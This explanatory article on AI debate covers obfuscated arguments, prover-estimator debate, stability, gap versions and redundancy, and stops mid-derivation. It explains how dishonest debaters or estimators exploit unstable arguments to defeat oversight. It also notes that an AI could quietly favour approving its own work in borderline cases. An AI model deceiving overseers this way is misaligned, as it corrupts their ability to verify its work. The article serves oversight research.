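# Restating unstable questions with margins, gaps and redundancy

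## What makes a question unstable, and why debate has trouble with it

A yes-or-no question is unstable when a small change in the estimates behind it flips the answer. Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 published papers on a topic support a certain claim. If 66 of them do, a few retractions don't change the answer, but if only 50 do, retracting one of those 50 changes it from yes to no. Unstable questions are a technical obstacle for AI debate, a family of methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too hard for a person to check. The strongest guarantees that theorists have proved for efficient debates cover only questions with a stable argument behind the answer.

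### How a debate works

The wider problem, which researchers call scalable oversight, is how to train an AI system on a task when its trainers cannot reliably tell good work from bad. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, some of which may be improper. It might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert reading the finished paper would find that hard to spot.

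In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a debate in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that the judge needs to read only the one small point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, rather than the whole argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with an example from code review. One debater submits a large change to a program, and a second objects that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The second picks one step of the trace, a call to a library, and denies that the library behaves that way. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second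 answers that the version in production differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to look up which version is running, and no one needs to understand the whole program.

In theory, debate greatly expands the set of questions that a judge with limited time can settle. By reading a single argument, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a yes has a short proof that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists think PSPACE is far larger than NP. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result in terms of rounds: if the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate certifies exactly the problems in PSPACE.

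Experiments on a much smaller scale also provide some support. In the 2018 paper, the "judge" was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When debating agents chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate as a way for a weaker judge to label a stronger model's answers for training.

The PSPACE result requires debaters to "play perfectly", which assumes they have unlimited computing power. An honest debater can then always find the flaw in a bad argument and point the judge to it. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

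### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on a series of debates between people, with human judges. They fixed several problems with the rules along the way, but there was one they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

The textbook example is factoring. Take a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but no one knows a fast way to find the two factors (the RSA cryptosystem depends on this). Suppose a dishonest debater asserts that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself. It divides the range of possible factors into, say, ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater has run the test, so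 it knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it doesn't know which. Whichever interval the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater divides it into ten smaller intervals and makes the same claim about each.

A 2,048-bit number, the size in Barnes and Christiano's version, has 617 decimal digits, so the intervals take about 617 rounds to shrink to single numbers that a judge could check by division. An honest debater who guesses at each round has a chance on the order of one in 10^616 of reaching a real factor. The debater making the wrong argument therefore wins, even though both debaters know the argument is wrong.

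Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could point out that factoring is notoriously hard, so a failure to find a factor proves little. They worried about how easily the pattern generalises, and they give a recipe for defending almost any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these steps is false, and which one depends on A. The debater then defends each step in the same way. To support A, they choose another equally uncertain statement B and assert that B implies A, and also that "B implies A" implies A. They support the other step likewise, with a statement C. There are now four subclaims, and each has a one in four chance of being the false one. At ten levels there are 1,024 subclaims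 and still only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

Honest arguments are often long and fail if any single step fails, so banning arguments of this kind would also rule out many honest ones. In debates about physics problems (icebergs, a train on a circular track, a ball on a string), Barnes and Christiano mapped out two of the honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. At the end points, the debaters' widest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable to ask. The judge sees nearly the same thing whether the argument is honest or dishonest. One debater vouches for a complicated argument, and the other insists that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

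One repair is to give up the recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater with realistic computing power always succeeds. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. For the code review, that means documentation complete enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. This defeats much of the purpose of debate, which was to look at only a small part of a big argument.

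### A prover, an estimator and two guarantees

The later work's main protocol is still recursive but gives the debaters different roles. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the subclaims and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the process repeats until the last round, where the judge checks a single claim directly. The prover earns reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, in proportion to their size.

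This weakens the factoring trick. An estimator that can't locate the factors among the ten intervals can spread its doubt over all ten. The prover must now point to an interval where that doubt is misplaced, but it can't locate the factors either, so it gains almost nothing from any choice.

The argument relies on the two debaters being about equally capable. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post explaining the protocol, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory models both as having the same stock of heuristics, as two copies of one model would. Irving expects a stronger prover to make arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

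A protocol like this has two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover with a suitable argument secures a minimum average reward against any estimator, however powerful. Soundness means that a dishonest prover does not profit on average, because for every prover strategy there is an estimator strategy that limits the prover's reward and does not take too much more computation. A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly can expect at most 70% of the honest prover's reward, plus a small error term that the estimator can shrink by computing more. Since this guarantee is about averages over many questions, it shows that training rewards honesty but does not ensure the right verdict in each debate. Li and colleagues later designed a successor protocol whose guarantee holds for each question, for the same class of stable problems.

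Soundness places no conditions on the prover's argument, but completeness requires provability and stability. Provability means that a single strategy available to the prover correctly answers the main question and every subclaim the decomposition may raise, including those at the bottom. The theorem allows exceptions on a small fraction of questions. This condition rules out an honest prover that knows the conclusion but couldn't answer questions about the steps.

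A provable argument can still be badly unstable. Suppose a large number is prime, and a prover argues this by splitting the range of possible factors into intervals and claiming that none contains a factor. The prover can answer every subclaim correctly, since a primality test settles them all at once, but a single false subclaim would make the whole argument fail.

### The stability parameter ρ

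Stability puts a number on how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the verdict. Start from the true answers to all the subclaims and let some of them go wrong at random, with one restriction: no individual subclaim may be wrong with a chance greater than ε. The errors may be correlated in any way at all. They may strike together, or take care never to coincide. The decomposition is ρ-stable at that point in the debate if, for every ε and every such pattern of errors,

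chance that the verdict flips ≤ ρ × ε.

So ρ is the largest possible ratio between the chance of a wrong verdict and the chance of error on each subclaim, and low values are good. The completeness guarantee applies only if the bound holds at every point the prover's argument might reach. This definition comes from the July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper. It replaced a 2025 definition, stated in terms of conditional probabilities, that had led to an error in the main theorem.

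A conjunction is true only if all its subclaims are true. If it has 100 true subclaims and we make one of them, chosen at random, false, each subclaim has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the verdict always flips. The ratio of these chances is 1/0.01 = 100. It can't be higher, because the verdict flips only when at least one subclaim is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the 100 separate chances. So ρ = 100, and in general a conjunction of n true subclaims has ρ = n.

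Now take the majority claim that more than half of 300 studies find that a drug works, when 200 of them do. To overturn it, at least 50 of the 200 favourable studies must be flawed, which leaves 150 out of 300. The lowest error rate per study that always flips the verdict comes from picking 50 of the 200 at random and overturning exactly those. Each favourable study is then wrong with a chance of 50 in 200, or 25%, so the ratio is ρ = 1/0.25 = 4. Again, no pattern of errors gives a higher ratio, because if each favourable study is wrong with chance at most ε, the expected number of flawed ones is at most 200ε, and the chance of 50 or more is at most 200ε/50 = 4ε.

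How errors are arranged matters a good deal, as the two examples show when every subclaim has the same 1% chance of being wrong:

| Arrangement of the errors | Verdict flips: conjunction of 100 | Verdict flips: majority, 200 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 63% | less than one in 10^50 |
| All subclaims wrong at once, or none | 1% | 1% |
| Worst possible arrangement | 100% | 4% |

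Errors do the most damage to a conjunction when they never coincide, because a single error can change the answer. Scattered errors rarely change a majority, which is most vulnerable when errors occur together in groups just large enough to flip the result. In both cases, ρ measures the effect of the worst arrangement. It is deliberately pessimistic because the errors in a debate come from an opponent who has every reason to choose that arrangement.

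Majority votes are not always safe, though. The example of the 99 papers from the beginning is also decided by majority vote, and Li and colleagues consider the case where 50 of them support the claim. An opponent has to check all 50, because any one of them could be the bad one. A single failure is enough to change the answer, so ρ is 50. With 51 supporters, two must fail, and ρ drops to 25.5. At 60 supporters it is about 5.5, and at 66 it is 3.9. ρ falls because the margin, the distance between the count and the threshold that decides the answer, grows while the rule for combining the evidence stays the same. Most of the benefit comes from the first few papers past the threshold.

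Strictly speaking, ρ is a property of an argument at a given state of the facts. A question may have several supporting arguments, and the prover needs only one that is stable. For the purposes of debate, then, a question is unstable when every argument the prover can efficiently produce and defend has a high ρ.

### How an estimator exploits a high ρ

In the earlier example of a conjunction of 100 true subclaims, an honest prover says that the main claim is true. A dishonest estimator says that it is certainly false, which is the largest possible lie. When asked for probabilities for the subclaims, the estimator says that exactly one is false but it can't tell which, so each has a 99% chance of being true. If one of the subclaims must be false, so must the main claim, so a check for consistency between the two rounds finds nothing wrong.

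The prover can now challenge any of the 100 subclaims and be right, but only by one percentage point, because the estimator has cut its error from 100 points to 1. Suppose the chosen subclaim rests on another 100. The estimator has only a 1% doubt to account for, so it needs a doubt of 0.01% on each new subclaim. After another round, the doubt is one in a million. When the judge finally checks a claim and finds it true, the estimator will have given it a probability of 99.9999%, which leaves almost no error to punish.

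The same trick fails against the majority of 200 in 300. To deny that claim with certainty, the estimator must treat at least 50 of the 200 favourable studies as flawed. Even if it spreads that doubt evenly, at least one study has an estimate that is 25 points off, and the honest prover can pick that study. If the study's own soundness rests on evidence with ρ = 4, the error is still at least 6.25 points after the next round and about 1.6 after a third. The error shrinks by a factor of at most ρ per round. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes by the same factor each round, so its designers must choose ρ beforehand.

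Splitting the conjunction into smaller conjunctions does not help. One would naturally break down the record of a long computation by saying that the whole is correct if the first half and the second half are both correct. A conjunction of two true subclaims has a ρ of only 2, but covering 100 steps in pairs takes seven levels, and seven halvings leave an error of 1/128. The prover cannot avoid the problem by putting everything on one level either, because the estimator must then assign probabilities to every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles with each added subclaim.

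The problem is hard to fix because an honest estimator can report the same numbers as a dishonest one. When a prover presents an obfuscated argument with one false step hidden among 100, an honest estimator should call the main claim false and give each step a 99% chance of being true. A dishonest estimator facing a true conjunction reports the same numbers. The protocol cannot reward one and punish the other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues put safety first and let the prover lose in both cases. They say that stability is a requirement "only for usefulness, not safety". If a question is unstable, an honest prover with a correct argument may go unrewarded, but a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average.

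Li and colleagues proved that no cleverer protocol can fix this if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. If every available argument has a sensitivity of ρ at each of d levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d questions to the judge. Dropping the second debater does not help either. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies proofs in which a single AI convinces a verifier, and it describes the same obstacle: if the result depends on every answer from the human judge being correct, the verifier has to check every answer.

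### How much this rules out

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement, because an argument based on imprecise human judgments is suspect if it depends on the exact value of every one. Chen and colleagues reason similarly that people make mistakes, and that an output that changes when a few human answers change was never very meaningful.

That is persuasive for a vote among studies, but less so for the physics problems, where even people arguing for the right conclusion could offer only long chains of steps. Beth Barnes made this point in the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, arguing that obfuscated arguments were always a problem of completeness. One can easily get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also throws out honest arguments, and recovering them is the hard part. Barnes read the 2025 definition as excluding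 any argument in which errors can accumulate, including mathematical proofs. The 2026 definition admits such arguments in principle but gives them a high ρ, which has much the same effect in practice.

Barnes allows that the debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used poor tactics and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. No one has shown how often that is possible. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their work does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

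A designer can respond to an unstable question in four ways. The first is to change the question so that the protocol is required to answer only in clear cases, which exclude the 50-out-of-99 situation. The second is to keep the question but add evidence, so that each subclaim is settled by a vote over several items and no single failure decides the result. The third is to re-encode the argument so that an error anywhere shows up in many places, where a few random checks will catch it. The fourth is not to use debate for the question, and perhaps to use another method, such as a machine-checked proof.

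The disagreements are about the assumptions and drawbacks of these responses. Voting works well only if the pieces of evidence fail independently. The protocol's designers had conceded that questioning the judge cannot verify this independence, and *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, takes up that difficulty. Demanding a wide margin makes the verdict safer but leaves more questions unanswered, and the margin a protocol is built for also affects how much training signal each debate yields. The definition of ρ doesn't settle how wide the margin should be, so someone has to choose.

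## Changing the question so that only clear cases must be answered

The most direct response to an unstable question is to stop requiring an answer in the cases that make it unstable. When 50 of 99 papers support a claim, a reader gains little from being told that a majority supports it. Complexity theorists formalize questions that leave out such cases as promise problems.

### Promise problems

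Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, wanted to know how hard a cipher can be to break. They defined a promise problem by two conditions on the input, a promise Q and a property R. An algorithm solves the problem if, on every input that satisfies Q, it halts and answers yes exactly when R holds. On any other input it may answer anything, or never halt.

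In the main example, a codebreaker has a public key, an intercepted ciphertext and a guess at the message. The promise is that the key is genuine and the ciphertext encrypts some message. The property is that the guess, read as a number, is at least as large as the message. Anyone who can answer this question can find the message by binary search, ruling out half of the remaining possibilities with each answer.

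The ordinary yes-or-no version would also require the codebreaker to recognise keys and ciphertexts that no one could have produced. This may be very hard, which could mislead a designer into calling the cipher secure. But a program that decrypts every genuine message would make the cipher useless, even if it outputs what Even and colleagues call "garbage" on the rest, so the question with a promise is the one that matters in practice here.

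Goldreich (2012) takes the same view of computational problems in general in the textbook chapter *Three Relatively Advanced Topics*. Goldreich argues that promise problems describe natural problems better, and that people already use them in every informal discussion. For example, someone who asks for the shortest route between two towns doesn't expect a sensible answer if one of the towns doesn't exist.

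A gap version is a promise problem about a quantity. It requires a yes above one threshold, a no below a lower one, and nothing in between. Goldreich's survey *On Promise Problems* (2005) lists gap problems among the main uses of promise problems, as a way to express approximation tasks. Goldreich (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems*, explains that they are needed because it is often hard to evaluate the exact quality of a solution but easy to tell good ones from bad ones. For example, suppose we want to estimate how often a given circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. Ten thousand random trials will usually give the proportion to within one percentage point, which is enough to tell 60% from 40% but not 50.001% from 50%.

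### Moving the edge and removing it

Requiring more than a bare majority doesn't create a gap. Asking "is X above t + ε?" instead of "is X above t?" moves the edge by ε and leaves it just as sharp. Suppose the question changes from "do at least 50 of the 99 papers support the claim?" to "do at least 60?" A literature with 50 supporters now gets a fairly stable no, but a single retraction flips the answer for a literature with exactly 60. That literature's ρ is 60, which is slightly worse than the 50 we started with.

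In the gap version, the answer must be yes if at least 60 papers support the claim and no if at most 49 do. If 50 to 59 papers support it, the judge accepts either answer. No single retraction can turn a required yes into a required no, because that would take at least 11 retractions.

To get the full benefit, the prover should defend only as much as its answer needs. Yes is acceptable from 50 supporters upwards, so a prover that answers yes has to show only that at least 50 papers support the claim. If 60 do, 11 of them must fail before that statement is false, so ρ is 60/11, or about 5.5. A prover that answers no has to show only that fewer than 60 papers support the claim. If 49 do, 11 of the other 50 would have to become supporters before that statement is false, so ρ is 50/11, or about 4.5. Between 50 and 59 supporters, both statements are true. A single hidden threshold in the middle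 of the band, at 55, would leave each side only about half the margin and raise ρ to 10 for yes and 8.3 for no.

This change makes each verdict less informative. A yes means only that at least 50 papers support the claim, and a no means only that fewer than 60 do. Goldreich is uneasy about a similar convention for search problems, where an algorithm may return a solution that nobody can certify as valid, only as not invalid. Goldreich prefers to drop the three categories and give each solution a score between 0 and 1.

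The same idea works for the papers. The judge can ask what share of them supports the claim, to within five percentage points, instead of asking for a yes or no. A prover that knows the share is 63% answers that it lies between 58% and 68%. That answer becomes wrong only if about 5% of all the papers change sides in the same direction, which makes ρ about 1/0.05 = 20. This holds whatever the true share is, so no literature is borderline and the question needs no promise. But a regulator who must approve or reject a drug still has to turn the share into a yes or no, and literatures near the cutoff for approval are then borderline again.

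### How the margin determines ρ

For a majority vote, a short formula links the margin to ρ. Let the winning side hold a share 1/2 + δ of the evidence. The calculation for 200 studies out of 300 carries over. An opponent has to discredit a share δ, picked at random from the winning side, so each winning item is wrong with a chance of δ/(1/2 + δ) while the verdict always flips. Therefore

ρ = (1/2 + δ)/δ = 1 + 1/(2δ).

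Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that ρ equals a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which gives a quick way to check that no other pattern does more damage. Each set of subclaims whose joint failure would flip the verdict gets a weight, and the sets containing any one subclaim may weigh at most 1 in total. The largest total weight possible under this limit is ρ. For a majority in which the winning side holds a share 1/2 + δ of the subclaims, every such set must include at least a share δ from that side, so the total weight is at most (1/2 + δ)/δ.

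The last column of this table gives the factor by which a dishonest estimator could shrink its error if the same margin held at each of three levels.

| Winning share | δ | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 66.7% | 1/6 | 4 | 64 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 11 | 1,331 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 51 | 132,651 |

Even a unanimous vote has a ρ of 2. Below a margin of about ten points, halving the margin roughly doubles ρ, and the instability compounds over several levels. The formula doesn't include the number of papers, so apart from rounding, 20 supporters out of 30 are as stable as 2,000 out of 3,000. This is because ρ allows for errors that affect many papers at once.

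### Rare failures

The distance from the threshold does not determine ρ by itself when the threshold is far from one half. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on an AI system and asks whether more than 10 fail.

If 15 fail, the answer is yes. To overturn that answer, an opponent must show that at least 5 of the 15 failures were false alarms. If the opponent picks 5 at random to discredit, each failure has a one in three chance of being picked, so ρ = 3.

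If 5 fail, the answer is no, and it is also 5 away from the threshold. To overturn it, an opponent needs 6 hidden failures among the 995 tests that seemed to pass. Giving each of those tests a 0.6% chance of having been a failure is enough, so ρ = 995/6, or about 166. If each test result has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the worst arrangement of errors has a 0.3% chance of flipping the yes and a nearly 17% chance of flipping the no.

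The difference arises because very few results support the yes and very many support the no. A third of the failures would have to be wrong to overturn the yes, but fewer than one in 160 of the passes would have to be wrong to overturn the no. This is a problem for AI safety, where people often want to verify that failures are rare, because a debate of this form can support an alarm much more easily.

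Widening the gap helps little. Even a perfect record of 1,000 passes has a ρ of about 91, because 11 hidden failures would reverse the answer. To bring the case with 5 failures down to a ρ of 4, the prover would need to defend only the claim that there are fewer than 254 failures. The gap version would then distinguish at most 10 failures from at least 254, which doesn't help anyone who cares about the difference between 10 and 50. The prover would do better with a different argument, such as one that shows why a whole class of failures cannot occur.

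### A margin at the top does not reach the levels below

Completeness requires a stable decomposition at every point the debate might visit, so a comfortable majority on the main question is not enough. In the literature where 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, an estimator that finds no majority must treat the equivalent of 17 of those 66 as flawed. That averages about 26 percentage points per paper, so for some paper the estimator's probability of support is too low by at least that much. The honest prover picks that paper, and the debate moves on to whether it supports the claim, which also needs a stable decomposition.

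Suppose that a paper's vote depends on 20 steps in its statistical analysis, all of which must be right. The estimator can then spread its 26 points of doubt over the 20 steps, at 1.3 points each. The stable overall vote forced the estimator into a large error, but splitting that error across the steps makes it hard to detect again. A paper's own vote may also be close to a threshold. If the paper counts as support only when its p-value is below 0.05, and the reported value is 0.049, a tiny correction to the data can change its vote.

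Restating the main question as a gap version addresses neither problem. Each subclaim needs its own margin, and the designer can't simply declare one because the subclaims depend on how the prover chooses to argue.

The prover can use some of the margin at the top to avoid weak subclaims. If 6 of the 66 supporting papers are borderline, the prover can leave them out and claim that at least 50 of the remaining 60 support the conclusion. This raises ρ at the top from 3.9 to 5.5, but the debate never has to examine a borderline paper. If only 52 papers supported the conclusion, leaving out 6 would bring the count below 50.

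### What a gap buys when counting large sets

In the examples so far, a gap has made it easier for an honest prover to win. A gap can also make it possible to check claims that would otherwise be far too hard. The best-known example concerns the sizes of sets.

Suppose a prover claims that a set is large. The judge cannot list the set's members, but can check a certificate that a given object belongs to it. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser devised a protocol for testing such claims, which *Lecture 20* (2025), a set of class notes from the University of Illinois Chicago, presents as a set lower bound. The judge will probably accept if the set is at least as large as the prover claims, and will probably reject if it is no more than half that size. The protocol guarantees nothing for sizes in between.

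Suppose the claimed size is 1,024. In the protocol, the judge picks a random hash function, a rule that assigns every possible object to one of 2,048 cells, and then picks one cell at random. The prover must produce a member of the set that lands in that cell, along with its certificate. If the set has at most 512 members, they occupy at most 512 cells, so the prover succeeds at most 25% of the time. If it has at least 1,024, some will share a cell, but on average they still occupy at least 768 cells, so the chosen cell contains a member at least 37.5% of the time.

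The judge can detect this modest difference reliably by repeating the test. In 400 rounds, a truthful prover succeeds at least 150 times on average, and a prover that has at most half the claimed members succeeds at most 100 times on average. A judge who uses 125 successes as the threshold will make a mistake less than 1% of the time.

Taking products lets the judge tell apart sets whose sizes differ by less than a factor of two. The prover works with lists of m members instead of single members, and the number of such lists is the size of the set raised to the power m. If the sizes differ by a factor of 1.1, lists of eight are enough, because 1.1 to the eighth power is about 2.14. For a factor of 1.01, lists of 70 are enough.

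This stops working for exact counting. To tell a set of a million members from a set with one fewer, the lists would need nearly 700,000 entries. For a set of 2^100 members, they would need about 10^30. Known protocols can certify exact counts, but they take many more rounds of messages, and most theorists believe that a fixed number of rounds isn't enough.

This result has two limits when applied to AI debate. First, the prover must find a member of the set that lands in a cell it did not choose, which may take far more computing power than a real AI system has. Second, the protocol can certify only that a set is large, because a prover can exhibit members but can't show that no others exist. The 1,000 tests raise the same difficulty, since showing that there are many failures is easier than showing that there are few.

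### The gap in doubly-efficient debate

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, already relies on a gap. Its two debaters write out a complete argument, and the judge checks one disputed step. In the 2024 conference version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as random, so a query put to a randomly chosen person gets a yes with some probability. The debaters argue about the outcome of a procedure that makes many such queries and then gives a final yes or no. The procedure must give a final yes with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. The theorem does not cover procedures whose probability of a final yes falls between those thresholds.

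The other requirement is a limit on sensitivity. Write O for the judges as they are, and O′ for any other judges, whose answers may have different probabilities. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′,

max over inputs x of |P[M says yes on x with O] − P[M says yes on x with O′]|
< K × max over queries z of |P[O says yes to z] − P[O′ says yes to z]|.

The condition requires that the final result change by less than K percentage points whenever no single judgment's probability changes by more than one percentage point. Any procedure of T steps satisfies this for a K of about T, so the condition is restrictive only when K is much smaller than T.

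Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a survey of n people who each answer yes or no. Misrecording a few answers hardly changes the average, but a single mistake changes whether the number of yeses is odd or even. They doubt that asking about such a statistic is even meaningful.

The two requirements together produce a margin. The correct answer can change from yes to no only if the probability of a final yes falls by more than 1/3. In a K-Lipschitz procedure, that requires at least one judgment to shift by more than 1/(3K), which is 33 percentage points when K is 1 and 3.3 points when K is 10.

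Under these conditions, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. Running the debate 101 times and taking the majority would raise this to about 98%. The number of human judgments grows as K², and the honest debaters' computing time grows as K² × T log T. The protocol therefore saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

Narrowing the undecided band is expensive as a result. Suppose the procedure draws some papers at random, asks a person whether each one supports the claim, and reports the majority answer:

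| Papers drawn | K | Undecided band for the true share | Human judgments, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33% to 67% | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 39% to 61% | 2.25 |
| 99 | about 8 | 48% to 52% | about 63 |

The constants are also enormous. When a debater disputes a step, the judge asks a sample of people about that step and compares their answers with the probability the other debater stated. With the paper's numbers, the sample for K = 1 is about 20 million people. A practical version would need far smaller constants, but the sample would still grow with K², because an estimate ten times more precise takes about a hundred times as many samples.

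The paper's opening example fits this theorem poorly. It concerns laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost governments and companies millions of dollars and every passage must be right. When people's judgments vary, the claim that all 100 passages of a contract are sound has a K of about 100 and no natural gap, so a designer would have to create a gap by encoding the argument differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a separate theorem, with no stability condition, for judgments that never vary.

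### Drawing the threshold at random

A gap version of a question needs a promise that no case will fall in the gap. Making the threshold random avoids the need for that promise. The judge draws a threshold uniformly from a range, say 45% to 65%, and asks whether the share of papers supporting a claim exceeds it, instead of asking whether the share exceeds a fixed 55%.

Suppose the debaters can estimate the share to within τ, and the range has width w. Their estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold only if the threshold is within τ of the true share. That interval has length 2τ, so the chance of an error is at most 2τ/w. If the estimate is good to one percentage point and the range is 20 points wide, the chance is at most 10%. This bound holds for every possible share, including those that would be too close to a fixed threshold to judge reliably.

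Learning theorists have used random thresholds since 2022 in replicable algorithms, which are designed to give the same output when rerun on fresh data from the same source. The two runs share their random choices, including the threshold. Their estimates differ slightly, but their answers differ only if the threshold falls between the two estimates.

The device also replaces a sudden jump in the probability of a yes with a steady rise from 0 to 1 as the share goes from 45% to 65%. K is then 1/w, where w is the width of the range, so a range of 20 points gives a K of 5. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the probability of a yes equals the share itself and K is 1, the same as for drawing one paper at random and reporting the answer on it.

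The timing of the judge's draw matters because a dishonest estimator that already knows the threshold can arrange its errors to push the share just across it. Drawing the threshold after the estimator has answered prevents this. If each paper has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the errors move the share by at most ε on average, so the chance that the threshold falls between the true share and the distorted one is at most ε/w. For a range of 20 points this is 5ε, however the errors are correlated and wherever the true share lies. On a single vote, every question then behaves as if it had a ρ of 5. The prover-estimator protocol assumes a fixed decomposition that both debaters know from the start, so adding a late draw would require a new proof.

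One drawback of random thresholds is that chance decides borderline cases. With a range of 45% to 65%, a drug that 55% of studies support gets a yes half the time, and two drugs with identical evidence can get opposite verdicts. This may be tolerable when the verdict is one of thousands of training signals, but it is hard to defend to a company whose drug was rejected. The method also leaves a small risk of instability at every subclaim, and these risks add up. If 60 subclaims each have their own random threshold and a 10% chance of landing too close to it, an average of up to six may be unstable.

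### What the undecided band costs

A gap version is less useful the more real questions fall in its band. If the shares in different literatures are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a band from 45% to 55% contains 10% of them. If they cluster around 50% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, it contains 38%. The band from one third to two thirds in doubly-efficient debate would contain 33% of the evenly spread shares and 90% of the clustered ones.

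The second collection is probably closer to what a debate protocol would face. People rarely need an elaborate procedure to settle a question unless the evidence is divided, and such questions tend to lie near the threshold. A threshold can also cause cases to cluster just within it, because a developer who may release a system with up to 10 failures has little reason to keep fixing problems once the count reaches 10.

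Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in the prover-estimator paper that if the debaters' training settles into an equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all questions correctly, provided that only a tiny fraction of the questions lack a stable argument. For a decomposition three levels deep with ρ = 4, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers requires that at most one question in 25,600 lack a stable argument. The theorem also compares each answer with a single correct one, so it doesn't directly apply to questions where both answers are acceptable. A designer would have to keep almost all of those questions out of the training set.

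An AI system can also answer cases in the band either way without being wrong. Goldreich calls in-between solutions "wild cards" because an algorithm that tells good solutions from bad may count them as either. If 100 of 1,000 questions lie in the band, a system with a slight preference for approving its own work could favour itself in all 100, and an audit of its individual answers would find no mistakes. A random threshold is better in this respect because the draw decides borderline cases instead of the system.

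Checking a promise can be harder than answering the question, so it is not always practical to find the cases in the band and set them aside. Even and colleagues give an example with two logical formulas. The promise is that exactly one of them is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true, and the question is whether it is the first. Either answer has a short proof, because a prover can show a choice that makes the relevant formula true. Confirming the promise also requires showing that no choice makes the other formula true, and no one knows a short proof of that in general. If the promise fails because both formulas are satisfiable, a dishonest prover can prove either answer without the judge noticing anything wrong.

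For a gap version, the check has a more basic problem, because whether a share lies between 45% and 55% is itself a yes-or-no question with a sharp cutoff at each end. If a literature's share is 55%, its answer to the original question is safe, but one retraction can change whether it counts as borderline. Letting the debaters answer "too close to call" would have the same problem if the judge had to check that every such answer was justified.

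## Keeping the question and voting over several pieces of evidence

A gap version of a question accepts any answer in borderline cases, but someone may well need a definite answer there. Redundancy keeps the question unchanged and makes the argument behind the answer tolerant of mistakes.

In the hardest literature, 50 of the 99 papers are supporters. If the judge classifies each paper with a single check, and each check has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the verdict is wrong about 27% of the time. If the judge instead runs five separate checks on each paper (one person reads the conclusions, another reruns the analysis, and so on) and goes with the majority, a paper is misclassified only when at least three checks fail. That happens to about one paper in 100,000, so the chance of a wrong verdict falls below 0.05%.

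The threshold is still sharp, and a yes still means that most of the papers support the claim. A genuine retraction would change the answer, as it should.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The theory behind this is older than AI debate. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a computer could work if each of its parts sometimes failed.

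In von Neumann's model, every gate gives the wrong output with a fixed probability ε, independently of everything else, so long computations become unreliable. Suppose a memory cell keeps a signal circulating in a loop, with a 0.5% chance of flipping it on each pass. The cell still holds the right value 68% of the time after 100 passes, but only 50.3% of the time after 500. Von Neumann described such an output as irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it has almost nothing to do with the input.

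The remedy is to build three copies of the machine and feed their outputs into a gate that reports the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The voting gate can also fail, so the error after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

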